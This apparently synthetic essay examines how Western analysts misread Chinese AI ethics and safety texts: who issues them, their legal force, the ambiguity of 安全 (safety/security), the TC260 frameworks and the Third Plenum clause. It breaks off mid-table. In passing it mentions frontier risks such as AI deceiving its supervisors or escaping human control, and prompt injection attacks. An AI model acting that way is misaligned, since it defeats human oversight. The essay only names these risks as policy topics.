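# How outside analysts misread Chinese writing on AI ethics and safety, and how to read it better

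## What outside analysts read, and the English categories they bring to it

Chinese ministries, Communist Party bodies, companies and scientists publish plans, rules, pledges and research papers on AI ethics and safety, most of them in Chinese. Analysts in North America and Europe read part of this output, often in English translation, and draw conclusions about whether China's leaders fear the dangers that American researchers fear, whether its companies intend to keep the pledges they sign, and whether an agreement with Beijing is worth seeking. Some of these conclusions have held up, but in other cases the analysts were too trusting or too suspicious.

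Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, lays out an argument common in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The conclusion fails if China would in fact slow down. Thompson, a journalist, kept meeting people in the AI industry who opened with "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended an American strategy that depends on knowing what China will do.

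### Who reads, and what they read

Think tanks produce much of the outside analysis of Chinese writing on AI, and consultancies sell such analysis to companies. When Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published comments by five specialists in its *Forum*. They included Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Samm Sacks of New America and Johns Hopkins, and analysts from the consultancies Trivium China and Eurasia Group.

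The commentators rely on a few translators. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University publishes English versions of Chinese policy documents. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes translations in his *ChinAI Newsletter*. He assumes that the people who know most about Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese, and he draws on government departments, think tanks, the press and "self-media", which are accounts that individuals or small teams run.

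AI companies now write about US-China competition too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), from the American developer of the Claude models, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and have only a limited time to secure that lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a stake in the question. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding attacked the paper for resting on assumptions it never tests. He added that many of the people best able to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to.

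These analysts read very different kinds of texts, including speeches by Xi, decisions of the Party leadership, and the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race with China to that plan. Analysts also read binding regulations, technical standards, statements of ethical principles, and a safety pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. They regularly read think-tank white papers too, such as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of work by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which sits under the industry ministry.

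Outside analysts also read scientists' papers and lectures, partly for what they might reveal about policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* openly assumes that ideas from leading intellectuals help to shape Chinese policy, and that their remarks therefore offer clues to where policy might go. They are only clues, because a scientist's opinion can circulate for years without any ministry acting on it.

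Even specialists sometimes have only part of the text. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that "the CCP knows where it is behind", in testimony that cites Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025. Arcesati notes in DigiChina that Xi's richest speeches on AI used to come from such sessions, but outsiders saw only summaries of them.

### Ethics and safety as two English-language camps

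English-speaking readers bring to this material a distinction between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In English, "AI ethics" usually refers to work on harms that existing systems cause, such as hiring tools marking down women or decisions being made that nobody can explain or answer for. "AI safety" usually refers to work on what very capable systems might do, such as deceive their supervisors, escape human control or help to kill people on a large scale. Policy writers often call these dangers "frontier AI risk", after "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time.

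The two camps share many worries but don't get along especially well. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes each side's main complaint. Ethics researchers make the "distraction argument" that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is hurting today. The engineering side replies that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything a developer can build.

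To measure the split, Roytburg and Miller took papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected 6,442 on ethics or safety, filtering first with 216 hand-chosen keywords and then with a language model. They then mapped who had written with whom. 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, and just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

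The result depends on the keywords, and it describes co-authorship better than what people care about. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 51% had used vocabulary from both sides. Still, the division is real enough that each side has its own conferences, and an analyst trained on one side will tend to sort a new document by that division.

Chinese authors may not sort topics the same way. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry issued six "ethical norms" for AI. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that one of them calls for AI to always remain under human control, which English-language writers would class as a safety concern. A reader who searched only for titles containing "safety" would have missed that norm.

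Four Chinese words cause much of the trouble:

- 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security"; the context decides which, and sometimes doesn't.
- 可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable", and leaves open who controls what.
- 治理 (*zhili*) usually becomes "governance" in English, and ranges from state administration to voluntary norms.
- 伦理 (*lunli*) usually becomes "ethics", and in policy often belongs to a larger field, 科技伦理, the ethics of science and technology.

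### Who can read whom

Chinese specialists know the English debate far better than English-speaking specialists know the Chinese one. This was the first lesson Ding drew in April 2019 from a year of translating. Chinese outlets translated and analysed a report on malicious uses of AI, a breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI, or an opinion piece by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li within a day or two, because a crowded technology press was competing for readers. Most Chinese researchers could read English anyway. "The reverse is not true," Ding wrote, in a passage that The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) reprinted.

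He also gave an example of the gap's effect. While Western headlines described Chinese technology giants as outspending Silicon Valley on AI, a Chinese investment writer, Li Guofei, published an essay based on interviews with insiders at Tencent. Li reported that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property, and that few of its engineers worked only on improving algorithms. Anyone who read Chinese could have corrected the headlines, but hardly any of the people writing them did.

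Seven years later, English writing on AI still reaches Chinese readers just as quickly. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four long English essays about advanced AI. One was "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which the WeChat account AI Era summarized the day after it came out. AI Era, known in Chinese as Xinzhiyuan, is one of the outlets Ding was translating from in 2018 and 2019. Most of the pieces drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and discussions on the question-and-answer site Zhihu about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000.

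Of the 61 sources, 85% took a neutral stance. Duff calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic engagement. That seems fair for the better outlets, but a neutral summary is stronger evidence that readers have encountered an idea than that they accept it.

The coverage that reached Chinese readers was also incomplete. Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The financial outlet Wall Street News printed a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts without orders from the state. So a Chinese reader may know the Western case for AI risk well but know much less about how the people making it see China.

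Chinese commentators study the people behind Western AI arguments as well as the arguments themselves. One commentary in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* traces Amodei's position to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that shaped much of Western AI safety work. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, answered Anthropic's May paper in under three weeks. Its writers found openings for geopolitical analysts in the company's job advertisements.

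Chinese documents are slow to reach English readers. China's national standard on the safety of generative AI services came out in April 2025 and took effect that November. CSET's English translation of the final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), is dated May 28, 2026. Comparing it with a next-day summary on WeChat is a little unfair, because CSET translates in full and with notes, and had already translated an earlier draft. But for the thirteen months between the standard's release and the translation of the final text, an analyst who couldn't read Chinese and relied on CSET was working from the draft.

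The number of people who could close the gap is shrinking. USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, most of them undergraduates on short programmes, down from 11,000 in 2019. In remarks published by China Daily, Mark Lambert, the State Department's China coordinator until January 2025, contrasted this "tiny little puddle" with the more than a quarter of a million Chinese students in the United States. Language study was declining before the pandemic. The USC US-China Institute's *Studying Chinese in America* reports that enrolment in Chinese courses at American colleges peaked in 2013 and had fallen 13% by the 2016 count.

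With machine translation, anyone can now get a readable English version of a Chinese document in seconds. It helps less with finding out that the document exists, who backs it, or what a stock phrase means to the officials who use it.

### From a text to a claim about China

Any statement of the form "China believes X about AI" that starts from a document depends on a chain of smaller judgements:

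1. Text: what is the document, who issued it, and is this the final version?
2. Translation: which English words stand for the Chinese ones?
3. Category: is the passage about ethics, safety, cybersecurity, censorship or something else?
4. Motive: why did its authors write it?
5. Practice: do rules, tests and conduct match the words?
6. General claim: what follows about "China", as opposed to one ministry, company or professor?

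A mistake at one link passes unnoticed to the next. In an invented example, a purchasing notice for office software contains the sentence 企业应确保人工智能安全可控, "Firms shall ensure that AI is *anquan* and *kekong*." Its drafters wanted a product that hackers can't break into and a foreign supplier can't switch off. An analyst who has seen only the sentence translates the two words as "safe and controllable". In English-language AI debate that pair suggests machines escaping their makers' control, so the analyst files the sentence under frontier AI risk and infers that officials fear losing control of advanced models. The analyst then looks for matching practice, finds Chinese laboratories that do publish research on that problem, and concludes that the Chinese government shares Silicon Valley's fear of rogue AI.

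A colleague translates the same sentence using "secure and controllable" and thinks of political control. The colleague then finds plenty of censorship in Chinese chatbots and concludes that Chinese talk of AI safety is a cover for censorship. Both analysts found real evidence at the fifth step, but neither had looked at the purchasing notice.

Even a careful analyst who gets each step right 90% of the time, given that the earlier steps were right, gets all six right only about 53% of the time.

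### Three readings since 2019

The most common outside reading has changed since Ding's first year of translating. In 2019 Ding was still arguing against the idea that Chinese people did not care about privacy or the ethics of AI. By August 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence that China does indeed share these concerns" about extreme risks, though it remained unclear which risks Chinese leaders had in mind. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark later made the claim more flatly, saying "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quoted Clark and disagreed, arguing that Chinese standards for "AI safety" put the Party's political security first.

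Outside analysts have not agreed on a single reading since. In September 2026 the Otago Daily Times published *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and later that month The Straits Times published *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The post also allows for a more modest reading, in which the essay expresses the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

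## Finding out who issued a text and what force it has

The dispute over the *Qiushi* essay is mainly about what it means for policy, not how it is worded. An article in that journal can carry great prestige without obliging any ministry or company to do anything. Readers have the same trouble judging the force of almost every Chinese text on AI. They can make good progress before translating the body by finding out who issued the text, whether anyone has to obey it, whom it addresses and whether it is final.

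### Reading the cover

Chinese announcements usually distinguish the body that issues a text from those that guide and draft it. For example, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's notice of a new AI safety framework, identifies the issuer as TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, gave "guidance" (指导), and research institutes and companies helped draft the framework. Calling it "a CAC framework" is tolerable shorthand, but the CAC issues its own rules when it wants companies to obey, and this text is not one of them.

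Words in the title give a first idea of a text's legal force. 办法 ("measures") and 规定 ("provisions") usually mark binding rules, while 框架 ("framework"), 倡议 ("initiative") and 白皮书 ("white paper") usually mark non-binding texts. For national standards, the code matters more than the title. GB marks a mandatory standard and GB/T a recommended one (T for *tuijian*).

English translations make it harder to tell whether a text is a draft or already in force. 征求意见稿 ("draft for comment") marks a text that may still change or be dropped. 试行 ("for trial implementation") and 暂行 ("interim") sound just as provisional, but they normally mark texts already in force. For example, the CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI have bound companies since August 2023.

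A label marking a text as a draft for comment doesn't prove that a ministry is consulting on it. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach") has this label after its title, but it was written by a Tsinghua University institute and Alibaba. In a machine translation without the author line, the paper would look very much like a government consultation.

### What each kind of text can support

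The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence of state policy to the weakest.

| Kind of text | Example | Force | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Third Plenum decision, July 2024, which calls for an oversight system for AI 安全 | Directs Party and state bodies; creates no direct legal duty for companies | The leadership wants action; the form and timing may still be open |
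| State Council plan | AI development plan, 2017 | Instructs ministries and local governments | What the central government wants built, funded or regulated |
| CAC rule | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | The state requires this of the companies the rule covers |
| National standard | Generative AI service standard, 2025 | Mandatory if GB; recommended if GB/T, unless a rule makes it compulsory | How regulators expect companies to meet their duties |
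| Standards committee's technical document | AI Safety Governance Framework | None of its own | Which risks regulators and their experts are considering, and which standards may follow |
| Norms from a ministry's expert committee | Ethical norms, 2021 | Soft law: no penalty of their own | Which principles the ministry is willing to see published |
| Foreign ministry position paper | Paper on AI ethics, 2022 | None at home | What Chinese diplomats want other governments to accept |
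| Think-tank report | CAICT governance report | None | Which ideas are circulating near a ministry |
| Industry pledge | Company safety commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | What the signatories are willing to promise in public |
| Scholars' proposal | Experts' draft AI laws | None | What some specialists want legislators to consider |

The texts on this list rank differently by political weight than by legal force. A company can't be fined for ignoring a Party decision, but ministries write rules to carry out such decisions. Texts with no legal force can also matter to companies. In an interview with state television, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that the 2026 framework isn't mandatory but called it a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies. He added that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. Analysts are therefore right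 to call the framework non-binding, but they have poor grounds for inferring that companies can ignore it.

Think tanks are further from the regulator, even when a ministry runs them. CAICT claims copyright inside the cover of its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) and asks anyone who uses the report's views to credit the institute. An analyst who introduces a quotation from the report with "Beijing believes" ignores that request and overstates the evidence.

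### Where attributions go wrong

In April 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Chinese Assessments of AI*, with commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers. Its introduction describes it as an assessment of "how Beijing is weighing the risks and challenges of AI". It draws on four translated texts: an article by a journalism professor and a master's student, a CAICT white paper, a piece by a vice-minister of science, and a report of a State Council meeting on reviving the countryside. Of these sources, only the vice-minister and the State Council can reasonably be treated as "Beijing".

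Arcesati attributes each argument to the people who made it and describes the set as a glimpse of policy and scholarly debates. Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, goes further and writes that the four documents "sketch the parameters of China's approach". He may well be right, but the professor and the student's worries about American hegemony are evidence of official thinking only if someone shows that officials share them.

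Another common mistake is to read advice as law. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework as "an updated set of rules" in *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*. The words "ChatGPT said:" appear above the description, so someone apparently pasted in a chatbot's summary without reading it closely. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards project, is also short, but it correctly names TC260 as the issuer and describes only risk categories, grading principles and guidelines.

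Databases can make the same mistake look more credible. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a Georgetown University collection of AI policies, lists the 2024 version as "enacted". For the 2025 version, Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* lists the policy instrument as "Cybersecurity regulation". A database has to assign every entry a category, and a specialist will check the original. But someone who downloads the entries to count China's AI regulations will include the framework, which imposes no duties.

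Chinese state media also blur who issued a text when they write in English. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) wrote that "the Chinese government has drafted" the 2025 framework. China Daily wrote in its editor's note to *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the government issued the 2026 framework. Both statements are loosely true, because TC260 is an official committee, but a foreign analyst could quote either newspaper accurately and wrongly conclude that the cabinet had adopted the text.

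Drafts can mislead analysts both when a passage is added and when it is removed. In 2024 TC260 added a mention of AI helping to create chemical or biological weapons to a safety standard, then removed it from a later draft. An analyst who read only the earlier draft could have reported that China was about to regulate this danger. The deletion might also have suggested that the committee had lost interest, but in September 2025 it discussed such weapons at some length in the second version of its framework.

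### Framework 2.0 and its two audiences

That second version, usually called Framework 2.0, is the most contested text of its kind. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that two bodies under the CAC released it: TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed. The CAC's announcement, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, classes it as a TC260 "technical document". The text was final but not binding, and TC260 issued a successor a year later.

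Much of Framework 2.0 would look familiar to a Western AI safety researcher. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also says humans should keep final decision-making authority, and it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, was suspicious of the familiar phrases. In late 2025 he quoted an expert interpretation that accompanied the framework. According to that interpretation, the framework serves to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so lays a foundation for Chinese AI "to expand globally". Colville suggested, "at the risk of sounding cynical", that an image appealing to people worried about AI safety might serve the government's wider interests.

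Colville doesn't name the expert and gives the sentence only in his own English. "Serves to" could translate 旨在 ("aims to"), which states a purpose, or 有助于 ("helps to"), which may only mention a welcome effect. Where the sentence appears also matters, because commentators on Chinese policy often end with a list of benefits, and foreign trust could be the main argument or the last item in such a list.

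The sentence is one expert's commentary, however well it is translated. Regulators circulate expert interpretations (专家解读) to explain and promote a new text, so these are better evidence than a professor's offhand remark, but they can't add a purpose to the document itself. The quotation supports the claim that somebody close to the process promoted the framework as good for exports. It doesn't show that the drafters were insincere about safety, since a company that hopes to sell abroad may have to pass real tests to win trust.

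Sheehan and Singer asked directly whether the framework was mainly for foreigners. They found some evidence that it was:

- The drafters tie the first version to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal of 2023, and to building consensus among governments.
- Both versions came out with an official English translation.
- The text calls for international cooperation, for example in sharing information about threats.

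Sheehan and Singer found more evidence on the domestic side and concluded that Framework 2.0 was primarily domestic. China released it during its own annual cybersecurity week, and at the United Nations the following week it presented a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. The follow-up work also makes theirs the better reading, because a text written only to impress foreigners wouldn't need a standards programme. Four months after the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, had since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

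It also helps to compare what one person tells each audience. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a Chinese explainer of Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer quote. In it he called extreme risks one of the most important additions and said the framework had brought existential dangers into policy considerations. In China Daily, he told English-language readers that the framework signalled China's resolve and that its labelling measures resemble American and European approaches. The English version is more diplomatic, as one would expect, but Hong raised existential risk with Chinese readers, which counts against the view that such language is meant only for foreigners. Neither Colville nor Sheehan and Singer make clear whether Hong also wrote the sentence about international trust.

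Domestic coverage of the 2026 version likewise gave more space to compliance than to the diplomatic message. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from a CAC technical centre complained that China still lacks regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Li also praised the framework as a reference for global governance.

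Other texts are meant for foreigners. A Xinhua commentary, reprinted by Qianlong as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (2026), calls action plans on AI cooperation and ethics from that July's Shanghai conference "international public goods". For regulation at home, it points to the amended Cybersecurity Law, special rules on generated content, and standards. To learn what Chinese companies have to do, analysts should start with the law and the rules, and treat the action plans as evidence of what China is offering other countries.

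### What documents are good for

Colville would rather judge China by how its AI systems perform, which does answer questions that no document can. But anyone can check a quotation from a document, and comparing successive versions shows when the wording changed. The 2024 framework referred vaguely to AI changing traditional views of employment. The version published a year later said that AI reduces the value of labour and significantly lowers demand for traditional workers. An interview with an anonymous official could hardly identify this change so precisely.

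Published wording also limits what officials can say afterwards. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for AI to remain always under human control. Two months later both phrases appeared, character for character, among the principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). A Chinese official who now argued in public that some AI could do without human control would be contradicting Xi as well as a technical committee. Because the framework copied these phrases from the speech, their appearance in both texts is not independent evidence of growing concern.

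Having the whole text also guards against selective quotation. In one sentence, Framework 3.0 makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and goal (出发点和落脚点). An analyst could quote one half to argue that China cares only about growth, or the other to argue that it puts safety first.

### Comparing American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) have made the most systematic use of such texts so far, in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, leaving out international declarations and think-tank reports to capture what each country tells its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in the original.

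The team sorted 430 quotations by the risk or form of governance they addressed. Two authors then separately rated how far the two sides agreed on each topic. They settled their differences by discussion and did not formally measure how often their ratings matched. They found strong overlap on four subjects: telling users how AI systems work, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and bringing different groups together to discuss governance. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap.

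The study is good evidence that people on both sides write about the same problems, often in compatible terms. It is weaker evidence that the two governments agree, because to a fair extent it compares the American government with Chinese companies. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, companies supplied 115, while Party and state bodies supplied 82, or about a third.

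Mixing texts with different issuers and legal force affects particular findings. Siddiqui and colleagues report moderate overlap on outside audits, but their Chinese evidence is an Alibaba white paper and a draft law written by scholars. They also report "a government requirement" in both countries for adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. For China, they cite GB/T 42888-2023, but the "GB/T" prefix marks it as a recommended standard. A regulation could make it compulsory, but they don't cite one that does.

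The scholars' draft law is hard to trace. The paper's text credits it to the China University of Political Science and Law in one place and to scholars at Northwest University of Politics and Law in another, while the reference list gives the China Law Society. All three may be partly right, since scholars from several institutions can write a draft together, but a reader can't tell from the paper whose proposal it is. The team made an exception to include this draft and one other because both might influence national policy. Geopolitechs was more doubtful in 2025, observing that many academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little effect on policymaking. Xinhua's July 2026 list of China's legal measures on AI contains no general AI law.

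Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how rules work in practice or the unpublished reasons behind them. They also warn that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would help most. Their American evidence went out of date faster than their Chinese evidence. They found strong overlap in two kinds of governance, using AI for safety and bringing groups together. The American evidence for both came largely from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, five months before the team presented the paper.

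## Translating 安全 as safety, security or both

Siddiqui and colleagues read their Chinese documents in the original but published in English, so they had to translate 安全 as "safety", "security" or both. English-speaking readers associate "AI safety" with rogue machines and "AI security" with hackers, spies and stolen models. Readers of a translation seldom know that the translator had to choose, so they attribute those associations to the Chinese author.

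### What 安全 can refer to

Chinese authors use 安全 for at least five kinds of concern about AI:

- Accidents and malfunction. Engineers who write Chinese standards for cars and industrial equipment speak of 功能安全 ("functional safety"). In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, warns of an AI 切尔诺贝利事故, a "Chernobyl accident".
- Attacks on a system. The general term is 网络安全 ("cybersecurity"). Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024) also covers 指令注入攻击 ("prompt injection attacks"), in which an attacker slips a model instructions that its operator never intended.
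- Content security, or 内容安全. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes made companies carry out a 安全评估, which Sheehan translates as a "safety/security evaluation". He explains that its purpose was to stop material that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic or social rights.
- Political and national security. Zhang and Xu, in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, use 政治安全风险 ("political security risks") for effects such as weaker public identification with the political system. Scholars at Huaqiao University wrote about 人工智能与国家安全 ("AI and national security") in an article that appears in English as CSIS Interpret: China's *A Reshaped World?*
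- Frontier AI risk. The British government's Chinese summary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) renders "the safety of advanced AI" as 先进人工智能安全.

The word next to 安全 usually shows whether it means safety or security. In 内容安全 ("content security"), for example, 安全 clearly doesn't refer to preventing physical accidents. But in 人工智能安全 ("AI 安全"), the phrase officials use in titles, "AI" doesn't settle whether 安全 means safety, security or both.

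The first AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which TC260 released in September 2024, covers all five kinds of concern. Colville's *Responding to AI Risks* (China Media Project, 2024) found that it lists false answers, poisoned training data, leaked state secrets, foreign governments blocking the AI supply chain, threats to 意识形态安全 ("ideological security") and, last, AI that competes with humans for control. Geopolitechs noted that the 2025 version added energy consumption and carbon emissions. No single English word fits this list, and "Safety" in the official English title is no worse than "Security" would have been.

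Other authors define the scope of 安全 differently. CAICT's latest report separates 人工智能安全 from 网络安全 and 数据安全 ("data security"), while TC260's document on testing generative AI, the basis for the later national standard, counts violations of "core socialist values" as 安全 risks, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

The sense of 安全 can even change within a sentence. In *人工智能监管政策与措施的国际比较及启示*, Wang, Chen and Xiong (2024) call the 安全 and controllability of AI an important part of 科技安全 ("science and technology security"). The first 安全 describes a property of the technology, while the second is part of the name of a branch of national security.

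### The cost to Chinese engineers

Chinese readers have trouble with the word too. In *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026), published in Chinese and English, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering urges his colleagues to stop using 安全 for both safety and security.

Zhao separates safety from security by the direction of harm, a rule of thumb he takes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems. Safety concerns harm the system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. A car's perception software creates a safety risk if it isn't good enough, even when nothing in it is broken, and a security risk if somebody can break into it remotely or poison its training data.

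Zhao admits that this isn't a complete definition, and that harm in one direction can cause harm in the other. For example, a cyberattack can disable a train's brakes, and an emergency maintenance password that engineers added for safety can let an attacker in.

His best example concerns a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Suppose the developers of a self-driving car claim they have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. The claim fails if an attacker can get past the signature check on software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives the road. A reviewer thinking about attackers would ask for a threat model, proof that the signature check works, and controls on suppliers. But if the review papers call both hazards and attacks 安全问题 ("安全 problems"), reviewers may ask only whether the developers' list of hazards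 was complete.

Having a single word also makes it awkward to discuss how safety and security are related. English-speaking engineers use "security-informed safety" for safety arguments that take attacks into account. Zhao complains that this can become 安全知悉的安全 in Chinese, roughly "safety-informed safety".

Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and translating security as 安保, or 安保性 when it names a property of a system. Chinese speakers already use 安保 for protecting people and premises. China's embassy in Peru, for example, has a 安保 liaison arrangement with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies. Zhao considered 安防 but thought it too closely tied to burglar-proofing and video surveillance. He rejected 保密性 because it means confidentiality, which is only one part of security.

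Zhao expects some resistance and thinks the strongest objection is that terms such as 网络安全 are already fixed in laws, textbooks and professional qualifications. He replies that he would leave those names alone and start with new papers, courses and glossaries. He adds that the old usage is spreading into checklists and database fields, where readers have no context to help them.

He answers people who think 安保 doesn't sound like computing by pointing out that "firewall" and "sandbox" didn't either. Others may say that safety and security are too entangled to separate. He replies that causes and symptoms are entangled in medicine too, and doctors still need to distinguish them.

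Zhao speaks only for himself, and the car review is hypothetical, so his essay shows how the ambiguity could mislead an expert but not how often it does. Even so, it is evidence against two suspicions that foreign readers may have: that officials invented the vagueness to confuse outsiders, and that Chinese speakers don't distinguish safety from security at all. Officials can take advantage of the vagueness, but engineers have the same trouble in standards for brakes and networks. Zhao writes that his colleagues know the difference between safety and security perfectly well but lack a short, settled way to write it.

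Zhao's rule is less useful for political texts. A chatbot that produces banned material affects its surroundings, so by the direction of harm it has a safety problem, yet translators normally call this content security. The rule also splits frontier AI risk. An AI escaping human control is a safety problem, but a terrorist using AI to build a weapon is a security problem, because Zhao classes misuse as security. English-speaking researchers often treat both as AI safety.

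### What each translation hides

A single English word is the easiest translation to read, but it hides the translator's decision. CADE called a 2025 framework an "AI security governance framework", while SESEC called the same one an "AI Safety Governance Framework". A reader who saw both could think that China had issued two. Chinese publishers' own English doesn't always help. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT put "Safety" in the title of their report, although one of its two main subjects is how large models can improve cybersecurity.

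Ding and Sheehan sometimes write "safety/security" instead, though Sheehan does so only where he finds the sense unclear. Readers can see from the slash that there is a problem, but not whether the Chinese author meant both things or the translator couldn't work out which was meant. The slash also doesn't show that "security" can include political and content security, which a reader thinking of hackers will miss.

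Translators who write 安全 as "safety/security" also find it hard to do so consistently. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) covers a short set of principles for "responsible AI" from the science ministry's expert committee. It has "safe/secure" in the preamble, "Secure/safe" at the head of the fifth principle and "safety/security" in the text below, but the sentence with "safety/security" ends with "AI security assessment". The Chinese has 安全 in all four places, but a careful English reader would conclude that the committee wanted assessments of security alone.

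Printing the Chinese beside the English hides the least. In his 2024 article for the China Media Project, Colville translates the two main groups of risks in TC260's framework as "endemic generative AI risks" and "application generative AI risks", and prints the original phrases next to them. Both Chinese phrases contain 安全, and neither contains 生成式, the word for "generative". His English therefore leaves out 安全 and adds "generative", which makes a framework for AI in general look like one for chatbots and image generators. Because he includes the Chinese, anybody who reads it can quickly see the difference.

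A gloss does little for readers who don't know Chinese, and other authors tend to drop it when they quote the passage. The most useful practice is to gloss 安全 where an argument depends on it and add a sentence on whether the surrounding text supports "safety", "security" or both.

English usage changes as well. The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate frontier models. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasise national security and criminal misuse. Zhao opens his essay with this case because the abbreviation stayed the same while "Safety" became "Security". The usual Chinese translation of both names is 人工智能安全研究所, so the change disappears.

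Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute could also mislead someone who reads Chinese policy in English. To match the British name, a translator might have chosen "AI safety" in 2024 and "AI security" a year later. An analyst who compared the two translations could then report a change in Chinese policy when only the British name had changed.

### The Third Plenum clause

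Much of the argument about whether China's leaders take AI risk seriously has depended on one phrase in the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Word by word, it means "establish", "AI", 安全, "supervise and regulate" and "system".

In the official English, the CPC Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a regulator with powers, while the official wording sounds more like a general aim. Both translate 安全 as "safety". Concordia AI pointed this out because English translations of some earlier documents used "security".

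The official translators' choice is some evidence of how people in the Party apparatus understood the clause. But the surrounding paragraph contains 安全 seven times, as a bilingual copy of the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) shows.

| Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|
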